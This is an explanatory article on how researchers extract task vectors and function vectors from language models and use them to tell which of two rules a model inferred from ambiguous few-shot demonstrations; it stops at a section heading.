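# Reading from task vectors which rule a language model has inferred

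## What does it mean for a prompt to fit two rules?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those predictions. After training, the model can still pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. For example, most models continue "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →" with "Cairo". Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights. Each input and output pair in the prompt is a demonstration. The last input, which the model must answer, is the query.

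A few demonstrations rarely determine a single task. For example, "put → put" and "spread → spread" could illustrate copying, since each output repeats its input, or the past tense, since English leaves both verbs unchanged in the past. If the query is "cut", both rules give "cut", so the answer doesn't show which one the model followed. If the query is "walk", copying gives "walk" and the past tense gives "walked". This makes "walk" a diagnostic query, one on which the two rules give different answers. The verbs come from *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025), which used them to build difficult prompts for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google.

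A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the list of numbers the model holds at one token position after one layer. Each token's initial representation doesn't depend on the surrounding tokens, and the layers then add context. Attention heads, small components inside each layer, add it by carrying information from earlier positions to later ones. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of context by taking a word's hidden state when it follows other examples and subtracting its hidden state when it stands alone. The model predicts its answer from the hidden state at the last token, so by the final layers that state must contain whatever the demonstrations contributed. Task vectors and function vectors are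 activations taken from the end of the prompt that carry the demonstrated task and can make the model perform it in another prompt.

### Three kinds of prompt

Two rules can share a prompt in different ways. Here each column is one prompt, without its query:

| Wholly ambiguous | Partly ambiguous | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| put → put | put → put | jump → jumped |
| spread → spread | spread → spread | talk → talk |
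| cut → cut | jump → jumped | play → played |

In a wholly ambiguous prompt, every demonstration fits both rules. In a partly ambiguous prompt, some demonstrations fit both rules, and the rest all fit the same one but not the other. In a conflicting prompt, some demonstrations fit only the first rule and others only the second, so neither rule fits all of them.

If the query is "walk", both "walk" and "walked" are acceptable answers after the wholly ambiguous prompt, and the model's choice shows which rule it favors. After the partly ambiguous prompt, only "walked" is correct. After the conflicting prompt, the model has to discount at least one demonstration or find a third rule that fits them all, such as alternating between the past tense and copying.

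A mechanism that explains a model's answers on one kind of prompt can also fail to explain them on another. Bakalova and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B ten past-tense demonstrations, seven of them with verbs like "put", whose past tense is the same word and so also fits a copying rule. The model still answered 95% of queries correctly. They then disabled most of the routes by which information moves between positions, leaving the model able to process each demonstration separately and pool the results at the end. This reduced model reached 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts and did about as well on copying. On the partly ambiguous prompts it fell to 56%, and its wrong answers were mostly copies. Tests on only the clear prompts would have suggested that separate processing explains nearly all of the model's performance.

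*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) places one corrupted example among valid ones that illustrate an arithmetic operation, and reports that performance varies with the corrupted example's position. It hypothesizes that models encode both rules during processing and can then fail to settle on the correct one. Even if that is right for prompts with conflicting demonstrations, it leaves open what a model does when every demonstration fits both rules equally well.

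### The posterior over rules

Probability theory gives a yardstick for how far each prompt should move a learner. Write $D$ for the demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and $P(r)$ for the prior, the probability of rule $r$ before the learner sees any of them. The posterior over rules is the probability each rule deserves afterwards:

$$P(r \mid D) = \frac{P(r)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid r)\,P(y_i \mid x_i, r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r')\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid r')\,P(y_i \mid x_i, r')}$$

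The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate rules. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, model in-context learning in this way: a hidden task determines which inputs are likely and then maps each input to its output. For two rules, copying ($C$) and the past tense ($T$), it is easier to work with the odds:

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(T)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid C)}{P(x_i \mid T)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, C)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, T)}$$

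In a wholly ambiguous prompt, both rules produce each demonstrated output with certainty, as they do when the input "put" gives "put", so every factor in the last product is 1. If the inputs come from the same distribution under both rules, every factor in the middle product is also 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, no matter how many such demonstrations the prompt contains.

Few English verbs keep their form in the past tense, so a prompt with three in a row is improbable. But if copying prompts use the same pool of verbs, such a run is equally improbable under both rules, because we assume the rule doesn't influence which verbs are chosen. The run therefore isn't evidence that the task is copying.

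The result changes when the rule influences which inputs appear. Copying works for any word, but the past tense works only for verbs. Suppose, for illustration, that copying prompts draw evenly from 10,000 words and past-tense prompts draw evenly from the 1,000 verbs among them. Then "put" has probability 1/10,000 under copying and 1/1,000 under the past tense. Each verb multiplies the odds in favour of the past tense by ten, so three verbs multiply them by a thousand, even though every output fits both rules.

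Psychologists call these two cases weak and strong sampling. *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) defines them for hypotheses about which items belong to a category. Under weak sampling, an observation can rule out a hypothesis but never favours one surviving hypothesis over another. Under strong sampling, the observations are drawn from the true category, so a hypothesis covering $|h|$ items gives each of them probability $1/|h|$, and observations that fit two hypotheses favour the smaller one. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which dogs and wolves both produce some substance. If someone picked the two animals at random, the hypotheses "canines", "placentals" and "all mammals" each keep a probability of one third. If someone picked them from a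 list of animals that produce the substance, the evidence favours canines (36 species) over mammals (5,000) by about 19,837 to 1.

Intermediate cases are also possible. Navarro and colleagues let $\theta$ be the probability that an observation is strongly sampled, so that an item consistent with $h$ has likelihood $(1-\theta)/|\mathcal{X}| + \theta/|h|$, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ counts all possible items. With $\theta = 0.5$, the factor of ten in the verb example drops to 5.5. In their experiments, most people generalized as if they assumed a mixture of this kind, but the mixture varied a lot from person to person. For a language model, the effect of ambiguous demonstrations would depend on which words in its training text tend to appear in lists that copy and which in lists of past tenses. An experimenter usually doesn't know this, and so can't assume that extra ambiguous demonstrations are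 neutral.

Tong and colleagues prove that if every two tasks differ in their distribution of input and output pairs, the posterior weight on the wrong tasks shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. If two rules share that distribution, no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. An instruction at the top of the prompt can still favour one rule, but in their model it contributes a single factor, however many times the prompt repeats it.

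Partly ambiguous prompts are simpler. Strict copying gives "jump → jumped" probability zero, so one such demonstration settles the matter, whatever the number of ambiguous ones around it. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, construct prompts of exactly this type. "aa → aaaa" may mean "add two letters" or "double the letters", and a single "vvv → vvvvv" decides for adding, in prompts of 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. (They fine-tuned their models on each task first, to make sure the models could use the decisive example.)

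The strict formula fails for conflicting prompts because it gives both rules probability zero. The usual fix is to allow for errors by assuming that each rule produces its own answer with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other rule's answer with probability $\varepsilon$. Each demonstration that fits only one rule then multiplies the odds for that rule by $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, and opposing demonstrations cancel. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and even prior odds, the conflicting prompt in the table (two demonstrations for the past tense, one for copying) gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of the past tense.

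All of this assumes a list of candidate rules, and Lepori and colleagues point out that Bayesian accounts typically don't explain where such a list comes from. For "put → put", the past participle is also a candidate. The query "walk" doesn't distinguish it from the simple past, since both are "walked", but a query like "sing" does, since the forms are "sung" and "sang". The posterior is therefore best read as a standard to compare a model against, given a stated set of rules and a stated prior. Whether a network computes anything like it is a separate empirical question.

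### Testing where the rules disagree

A language model's prior can be studied through its behaviour. In 2022 Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths introduced a way to measure which features a learning system prefers, and Chan and colleagues applied it to in-context learning the same year. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) use a similar framing for language models on ordinary text-classification tasks in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They take two features of a text, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each with value 0 or 1. The label equals both features in every demonstration, but the features differ in every test input. The model's $h_1$-accuracy is the share of test inputs on which its answer matches $h_1$. Because there are only two labels, $h_1$-accuracy and $h_2$-accuracy add up to 1, and 0.5 means no overall preference.

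In one case from Si and colleagues, the label 1 goes with positive film reviews and 0 with negative restaurant reviews, so the task could be sentiment or topic. A positive restaurant review distinguishes the two, since its label would be 1 for sentiment and 0 for topic. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, eight per label, with bare digits as labels to avoid hinting at the task. Si and colleagues averaged the results over three sets of prompts and 1,200 test inputs. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the base model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

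Both davinci and text-davinci-002 strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length or final punctuation. Their preferences differed on other tasks. When the label could depend either on whether one sentence follows from another or on whether the text came from a government document or a work of fiction, davinci used the source of the text on 87.9% of test inputs and text-davinci-002 on only 28.7%. On toxic comments, neither showed a clear preference.

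Si and colleagues also replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that fit only the intended feature, which makes the prompt partly ambiguous. With the error rate of 0.05 used earlier, eight such demonstrations should shift the odds by a factor of about 17 billion. Yet when the intended feature was the less usual one, text-davinci-002 followed it on roughly 52% of test inputs on average, up from 30.5%. Adding a templated explanation to each demonstration produced a larger gain, of 33.8 points. The model may have had a strong prior for the usual feature, or it may have been poor at detecting some of the alternatives, since most attempts to steer it toward features like length and word overlap had little effect. Accuracy on test inputs can't separate these two explanations.

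Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, applied the same idea to models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o families that take both images and text. Given that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", a model had to name a yellow cube. The models generally favoured shape over colour, usually more so with pictures than with descriptions. They gave more weight to colour when a description mentioned it first, as in "color red and shape cube", although the order doesn't change the facts. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat word order as a sign of what the speaker finds relevant. If so, this is another instance of the assumption about sampling, in which how someone chose and phrased the examples is evidence about the rule.

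In one of their tasks, which used a single category and text descriptions, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the label to objects that matched only in shape or only in colour. We would expect this from a model that required both to match. A test that forces a choice between two rules would have hidden this third rule.

### Why an unintended rule matters

People usually judge whether a model has understood a task by whether its answers are right, but an unintended rule also gives right answers wherever it agrees with the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "j + o − 6", asking the user for any unknown values first. All ten demonstrations had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given "6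 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt had told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Its behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer", which matches the intended rule whenever the expression has at least one unknown.

Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for such cases, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers need to check that the system hasn't simply failed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of agents trained by trial and error, checks this with "distinguishing" levels of a game, where the intended goal and a substitute call for different actions. The agents that scored badly on the intended goal in these levels could still pursue the substitute.

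More capable models can also reach right answers by unintended rules. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, had models solve grid puzzles and state the rule behind each solution. When the grids were encoded as text, about 27% of the correct solutions from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. The figure for people was about 7%, though roughly 19% of the rules people gave were impossible to classify. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that encoded each colour, and removed the first two. This rule worked on every demonstration but failed on the test grid.

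Diagnostic queries detect such a rule only if someone has thought of it and written a query for it. They also reveal little about how the model arrived at its answer. An $h_1$-accuracy of 0.5 could come from a model that settles on sentiment after half of the prompts and on topic after the other half, or from one that keeps both rules after every prompt and applies one or the other depending on the new input. When demonstrations fit two rules, does a model commit to one or hold both? And can anyone tell which it has done from its hidden states, before testing it on a query where the rules give different answers?

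## How are task vectors and function vectors extracted?

Two research groups arrived at the idea independently in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a whole hidden state from the end of a prompt and called it a task vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, added up the outputs of a few attention heads and called the sum a function vector. Both groups then put their vector into the model while it processed a prompt with no demonstrations, to see whether it would do the task anyway. This step is called injection. (Other researchers had already used "task vector" for a direction in a model's weights, which is a different thing.)

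### The hidden state at the last arrow

Hendel and colleagues treat in-context learning as two steps. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T([S,x])$ for the model's answer. A learning step $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$, and an application step $f$ uses that vector to answer the query:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

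For this to be a real division of labour, $\theta$ must not depend on the query, and $f$ must not go back to the demonstrations. Nothing in a language model's design guarantees either. Their prompts end with a query and an arrow, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They guessed that the early layers build $\theta$ at the final arrow and the later layers apply it. But attention heads at the arrow can draw on the query and on the demonstrations in every layer, so the procedure has to cut both connections:

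1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", in place of the real one.
2. Copy the hidden state at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Run the model again on just the real query and an arrow, "Corn →". At layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of $\theta$. The model then answers the real query in a fresh run, without the demonstrations in its prompt. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of replacing it, but this worked poorly.

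The dummy query could itself affect $\theta$. To check, the researchers made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task lay closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. Each vector came from a single prompt, so one prompt is enough, at least for clear tasks, to produce a vector near the others for its task.

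Hendel and colleagues chose the layer $L$ by testing different layers on a separate set of examples and keeping the one that gave the highest accuracy. In LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer. A plausible reason is that the arrow's hidden state contains too little information about the task at earlier layers, and after later layers, too few layers remain to apply the task to a new query.

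The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the injected vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, average accuracy was only 10–20%. Results varied widely around these averages. In LLaMA 13B, the past-tense vector gave 100% accuracy, against 98% with demonstrations and 1% with neither. For naming the previous letter of the alphabet, the same model's accuracy was 34% with the vector and 50% with demonstrations. In Pythia 2.8B, the vector for translating English into Spanish gave 26%, against 76% with demonstrations.

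### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

In an ordinary run, the later layers can also use the demonstrations, so they might not rely on $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model demonstrations of one task, A, while overwriting the hidden state at the final arrow with the vector for another task, B. The last column below gives the range over all seven models in their tests without demonstrations or injection.

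| Demonstrations (task A) | Injected vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no injection | Accuracy on B, with injection | Accuracy on B, with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% | 0% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% | 30–96% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% | 0% |

In all three cases, the models usually performed the injected task. The result is most convincing for the "-ing" form and for uppercase, which the models never produced without help. The list tasks are weaker evidence because several models tend to give the first item anyway, so overwriting the "last item" state with almost anything might have led to that answer. For the first and second pairs, more than a fifth of answers didn't fit the injected task, and Hendel and colleagues don't report how many of these still followed the demonstrations.

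This experiment set clear sources of information against each other and tested which one the later layers use. For these tasks, they mostly use the hidden state at the arrow, so that state is a reasonable place to look for the model's choice of rule. A conflicting prompt is different because its demonstrations disagree among themselves.

### From a hidden state to a few heads

Todd and colleagues first averaged the hidden states at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J then gave the right antonym for 24.3% of new words with no demonstrations in the prompt. They suspected they could find a cleaner vector, because a hidden state contains much besides the task.

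Each layer of a model adds to the hidden state from the layer before:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a component that processes each position separately. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so any information the end of the prompt contains about the demonstrations must have come through them. The search can therefore be limited to attention heads.

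For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues collect a set $P_t$ of prompts with ten demonstrations, keeping only those that the model answers correctly. They average each head's output at the last token:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then make prompts with shuffled labels, in which each input has a random output from the same task, as in "France → Tokyo, Japan → Cairo". These prompts have the usual format and vocabulary but no consistent rule. The model does worse on them, but GPT-J still answered 39.1% correctly over six tasks, since even wrong pairs can suggest that the answer should be, say, a capital city.

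Next, they run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ and replace the output of a single head with its average from the good prompts. If the head carries the task, this should repair some of the damage. The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

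The notation $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ means the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the prompt $\tilde{p}$. For example, if replacing one head's output raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.25, the effect is 0.15. With $K$ tasks and $M$ shuffled prompts for each, averaging over all of them gives the head's average indirect effect (AIE):

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{KM} \sum_{t=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i})$$

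Here $\tilde{p}_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, and kept the ten heads with the highest averages out of 448. For most tasks, further heads added little. Larger models needed more, up to 100 heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The chosen heads in GPT-J sit mainly in the early-middle layers, and most of their attention goes to the outputs of the demonstrations. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the chosen heads, the set $\mathcal{A}$ (not the learning step of Hendel and colleagues):

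$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

They inject $v_t$ by adding it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. This preserves the existing hidden state, which Hendel and colleagues overwrite.

Across six tasks without demonstrations, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while the averaged hidden state reached only 9.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These tests included only queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so the percentages measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Accuracy again varied widely by task. In one test, it was 83.2% with the vector for capital cities and only 19.7% with the vector for the past tense.

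Function vectors also work in text that looks nothing like a list of examples. After the words 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J almost never gave an antonym on its own, but it did so 55.2% of the time when the antonym vector was added. Adding the vector in the last layers had almost no effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, since a vector that simply made certain words more likely should also work in the last layers.

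A later study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), applied the procedure to Gemma-2 2B with two abstract patterns, ABA and ABB, building each vector from 29 heads. Injecting the vectors raised accuracy without demonstrations from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB. Random vectors of the same norm lowered accuracy to 0.5%, which shows that the vector's content matters, and not just the disturbance of adding one. The study had to multiply the function vectors by 25 and inject them at layer 12, so the best settings depend on the model.

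Selecting heads this way affects comparisons between two rules, because averaging over many tasks favours heads that serve many tasks. A head that matters only for copying could rank too low to be included. The procedure also tests one head at a time, so it can miss heads that matter only in combination.

### Function-vector heads or induction heads?

Before 2023, induction heads were the main candidate explanation for in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" once, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

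They gave every head two scores. The function-vector score is the causal indirect effect described above, averaged over tasks. For the induction score, they showed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measured how much of the head's attention at each repeated token went to the token that came next the first time.

The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores were mostly different from the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. The two sets didn't overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since in most models function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Disabling induction heads can therefore accidentally damage the function-vector mechanism.

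Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model by replacing each head's output with its average over their tasks. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and a separate 19 to measure accuracy, with ten demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts per task. For comparison, they also disabled heads at random. They first removed the top-scoring function-vector heads or the top-scoring induction heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did.

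In a second round, they removed induction heads but kept any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt performance about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

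This result contradicted earlier findings. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled a small share of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns dropped by up to about 32%, close to chance, and the demonstrations lost most of their benefit on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like these partly to the overlap, which earlier work hadn't controlled for. But their own tests used natural-language tasks, so induction heads may still matter for abstract patterns.

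Researchers also disagreed because they measured different things under the name of in-context learning. Some tracked how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for this measure in models with more than 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division in three models. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from demonstrations more than removing induction heads did. In the two with unusual designs, induction heads became more important for predicting tokens late in a long text.

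Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some function-vector heads support the correct answer and others suppress it. The study examined heads that respond to the labels in the demonstrations, using two families of numerical rules and three Pythia models. Removing the suppressors raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing either group alone clearly changed the model's average preference for the correct answer, but removing both left it unchanged. Disabling supporters and suppressors together can therefore make the heads look less important than they are. Todd and colleagues selected heads by a different method, keeping only those that help most on average, so a function vector built their way probably leaves out most of the suppressors.

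For the kind of task that Yin and Steinhardt tested, function-vector heads are the better place to look for the inferred rule. The evidence is average accuracy on prompts whose demonstrations were meant to show a single rule, so it doesn't show what the heads encode after a particular ambiguous prompt.

### Subtracting what was there already

A hidden state at the end of a prompt also reflects the query, the format and the position, none of which come from the demonstrations. A common remedy is to subtract the hidden state that the model has without them. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, do this separately for each query $x_i$ and then average over $N = 256$ queries:

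$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_{\text{demo}}(x_i) - h_{\varnothing}(x_i) \right)$$

Here $h_{\text{demo}}$ is the last token's hidden state with demonstrations and $h_{\varnothing}$ is the same state without them. Both terms use the same query, so its contribution largely cancels. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means, so this is often called the difference of mean hidden states.

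Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, also describe the original task vector as a difference, which they add to the hidden state of a new query. Adding the difference back to the query it came from is the same as overwriting, since $h_{\varnothing}(x) + (h_{\text{demo}}(x) - h_{\varnothing}(x)) = h_{\text{demo}}(x)$. When the vector is applied to a different query, overwriting also carries over whatever the old query left in the hidden state, while adding the difference carries over only the change that the demonstrations made.

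Yang and colleagues found that the performance of extracted vectors depends heavily on where they are injected, and proposed training a vector directly instead. They start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it until the model answers correctly without demonstrations. In Llama 3.1 8B, these trained vectors performed better than both task vectors and function vectors at every layer. But they can't be used to find out which rule a model has inferred, because the training data determine which task the vector produces. A vector trained on past-tense answers would produce the past tense whatever a given prompt had led the model to do.

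### Why the vector has to come from one prompt

Todd and colleagues computed the original function vectors by averaging over 100 prompts. Averaging helps when the task is clear, because it keeps what the prompts have in common and removes traces of particular words, but if the prompts are ambiguous, it also removes information about which rule the model chose for each one.

Suppose the summed output of the heads is $v_C$ when the model has settled on copying and $v_T$ when it has settled on the past tense. If it settles on each after half of 100 wholly ambiguous prompts, the average is

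$$\frac{1}{100}\left(50\,v_C + 50\,v_T\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} v_C + \tfrac{1}{2} v_T$$

Suppose instead that the heads produce $\tfrac{1}{2} v_C + \tfrac{1}{2} v_T$ after every prompt. The average is the same, so a model that always mixes the two rules would have the same function vector as a model that uses only one rule on each prompt.

Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly, as Todd and colleagues do, causes another problem when a diagnostic query has two acceptable answers. If we kept only the prompts after which the model turned "walk" into "walked", we would be selecting prompts by the same choice that we want to read from the vector.

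Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, avoid the average. They find the function-vector heads with the procedure of Todd and colleagues, but then sum the outputs of those heads on a single prompt $p$:

$$v_{\text{FV}}(p) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} a(p)$$

This is the per-prompt function vector. It differs from $v_t$ only in that the output $a(p)$ on one prompt replaces each averaged output $\bar{a}^{\,t}$. But the model that settles on a different rule each time would now produce two groups of vectors, and the model that never settles would produce one group between them. Wang and colleagues used these vectors to work out how the individual demonstrations in a prompt add up.

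Researchers test a per-prompt vector by multiplying it by a scaling factor, adding it to the hidden state in prompts without demonstrations, and measuring accuracy on many new queries. They try a range of layers and factors and report the best result. For Gemma-2 2B, the vector came from 20 heads, and they tried the first ten layers and factors from 1 to 25. The best result shows what a vector can make the model do under favourable conditions, but not that it had that effect at its natural strength in the original run.

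A vector from a single prompt is also noisier because it contains traces of the query and of the demonstrations' wording that an average would have removed. One remedy is to keep the demonstrations fixed and vary only the query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) take a similar approach in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They record how one set of demonstrations changes the hidden state on many queries, then fit a linear map that predicts the change for a new query from its hidden state without demonstrations. They prefer the map to an average because the effect of the demonstrations varies with the query, which a constant vector can't capture. On eight classification benchmarks and five models, their method improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier kinds of task vector.

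That variation matters even more when a prompt fits two rules. After the same demonstrations, a model could copy one query and put the next in the past tense. Averaging over queries would hide this, as averaging over prompts does. The safest comparison uses a separate vector for each combination of demonstrations and query, and keeps the query the same when comparing sets of demonstrations.

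## How would one tell from a vector which of two rules is active?

A vector from a single prompt is a list of thousands of numbers with no labels to show which rule is active, so researchers compare it with reference vectors from prompts that fit only one of the two rules. Let $a$ be the reference for copying, from prompts like "jump → jump, play → play", and $b$ the reference for the past tense, from prompts like "jump → jumped, play → played". Each reference can be an average over many prompts, because the model is likely to infer the same rule from all of them. The vector to interpret, $v$, has to come from one ambiguous prompt.

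### Measuring where the vector lies

Every mixture of the two references has the form $\lambda a + (1-\lambda)b$, and these mixtures form the straight line through $a$ and $b$. The mixing coefficient is the value of $\lambda$ at the point on this line closest to $v$:

$$\lambda = \frac{(v-b)\cdot(a-b)}{|a-b|^2}$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A coefficient of 1 puts $v$ level with the copying reference, and 0 puts it level with the past-tense reference. The distance from $v$ to the line measures what the two references can't account for:

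$$d = |v - (\lambda a + (1-\lambda)b)|$$

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with $a = (4, 0)$ and $b = (0, 3)$. Then $a-b = (4, -3)$, and its squared length is 25. For $v = (2, 1.5)$, we have $v-b = (2, -1.5)$. The dot product of $v-b$ and $a-b$ is $8 + 4.5 = 12.5$, so $\lambda = 12.5/25 = 0.5$. Since $v$ is exactly halfway between the references, nothing is left over.

For $v = (2, 4)$, we have $v-b = (2, 1)$. The dot product is $8 - 3 = 5$, so $\lambda = 0.2$. The closest point on the line is $(0.8, 2.4)$, which is 2 units from $v$. This distance is large compared with the 5 units between the references, which suggests that $v$ contains something other than the two rules.

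The coefficient can mislead without the vector's distance from the line. Suppose a model has inferred no rule and its vector is $(0, 0)$. The formula gives 0.36, which looks like a mild preference for the past tense, but the vector lies 2.4 units from the line. The coefficient can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For $(8, -3)$ it is 2, which could mean that the prompt evokes copying more strongly than the reference prompts do, and rounding the coefficient down to 1 would hide that.

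Subtracting the same vector from $a$, $b$ and $v$ changes neither number. It therefore makes no difference here that Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, first subtract the average over all tasks. (They also fit mixtures of more than two references, with shares that add up to 1.)

Real vectors never lie exactly on the line, because they contain traces of the query and of the demonstrations' wording. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. If the traces spread evenly over all directions, a vector could lie as far from its reference as the two references lie from each other, and the error in its coefficient would still typically be only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. The traces in a real model are unlikely to spread so evenly, so one can check by computing the coefficient and the distance from the line for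 new prompts that fit only one rule. A coefficient of 0.5 is informative if individual copying prompts give values near 1 and individual past-tense prompts give values near 0. If these prompts typically lie 2 units off the line, the same distance for an ambiguous prompt isn't evidence of a third rule.

A vector from a single prompt can fail this test. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a three-layer model trained on linear regression, where each task is a different set of numerical weights. With vectors from one prompt, the model performed no better than chance, but it improved steadily as the vectors were averaged over more prompts, up to 50. Regression tasks can be extremely similar, which makes them hard to separate. Hendel and colleagues found that single-prompt vectors for word tasks did cluster by task, so the problem is probably smaller there, but the vectors for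 two closely related rules might still be too close to distinguish.

A plot can also hide how far a vector is from the line between two reference vectors. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) plots task vectors from Llama-3 8B on two axes chosen to separate the tasks. These axes show roughly where a vector lies between two tasks but leave out every other direction, so a vector that appears midway between two references may be far from the line.

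### Blended vectors or a split between prompts?

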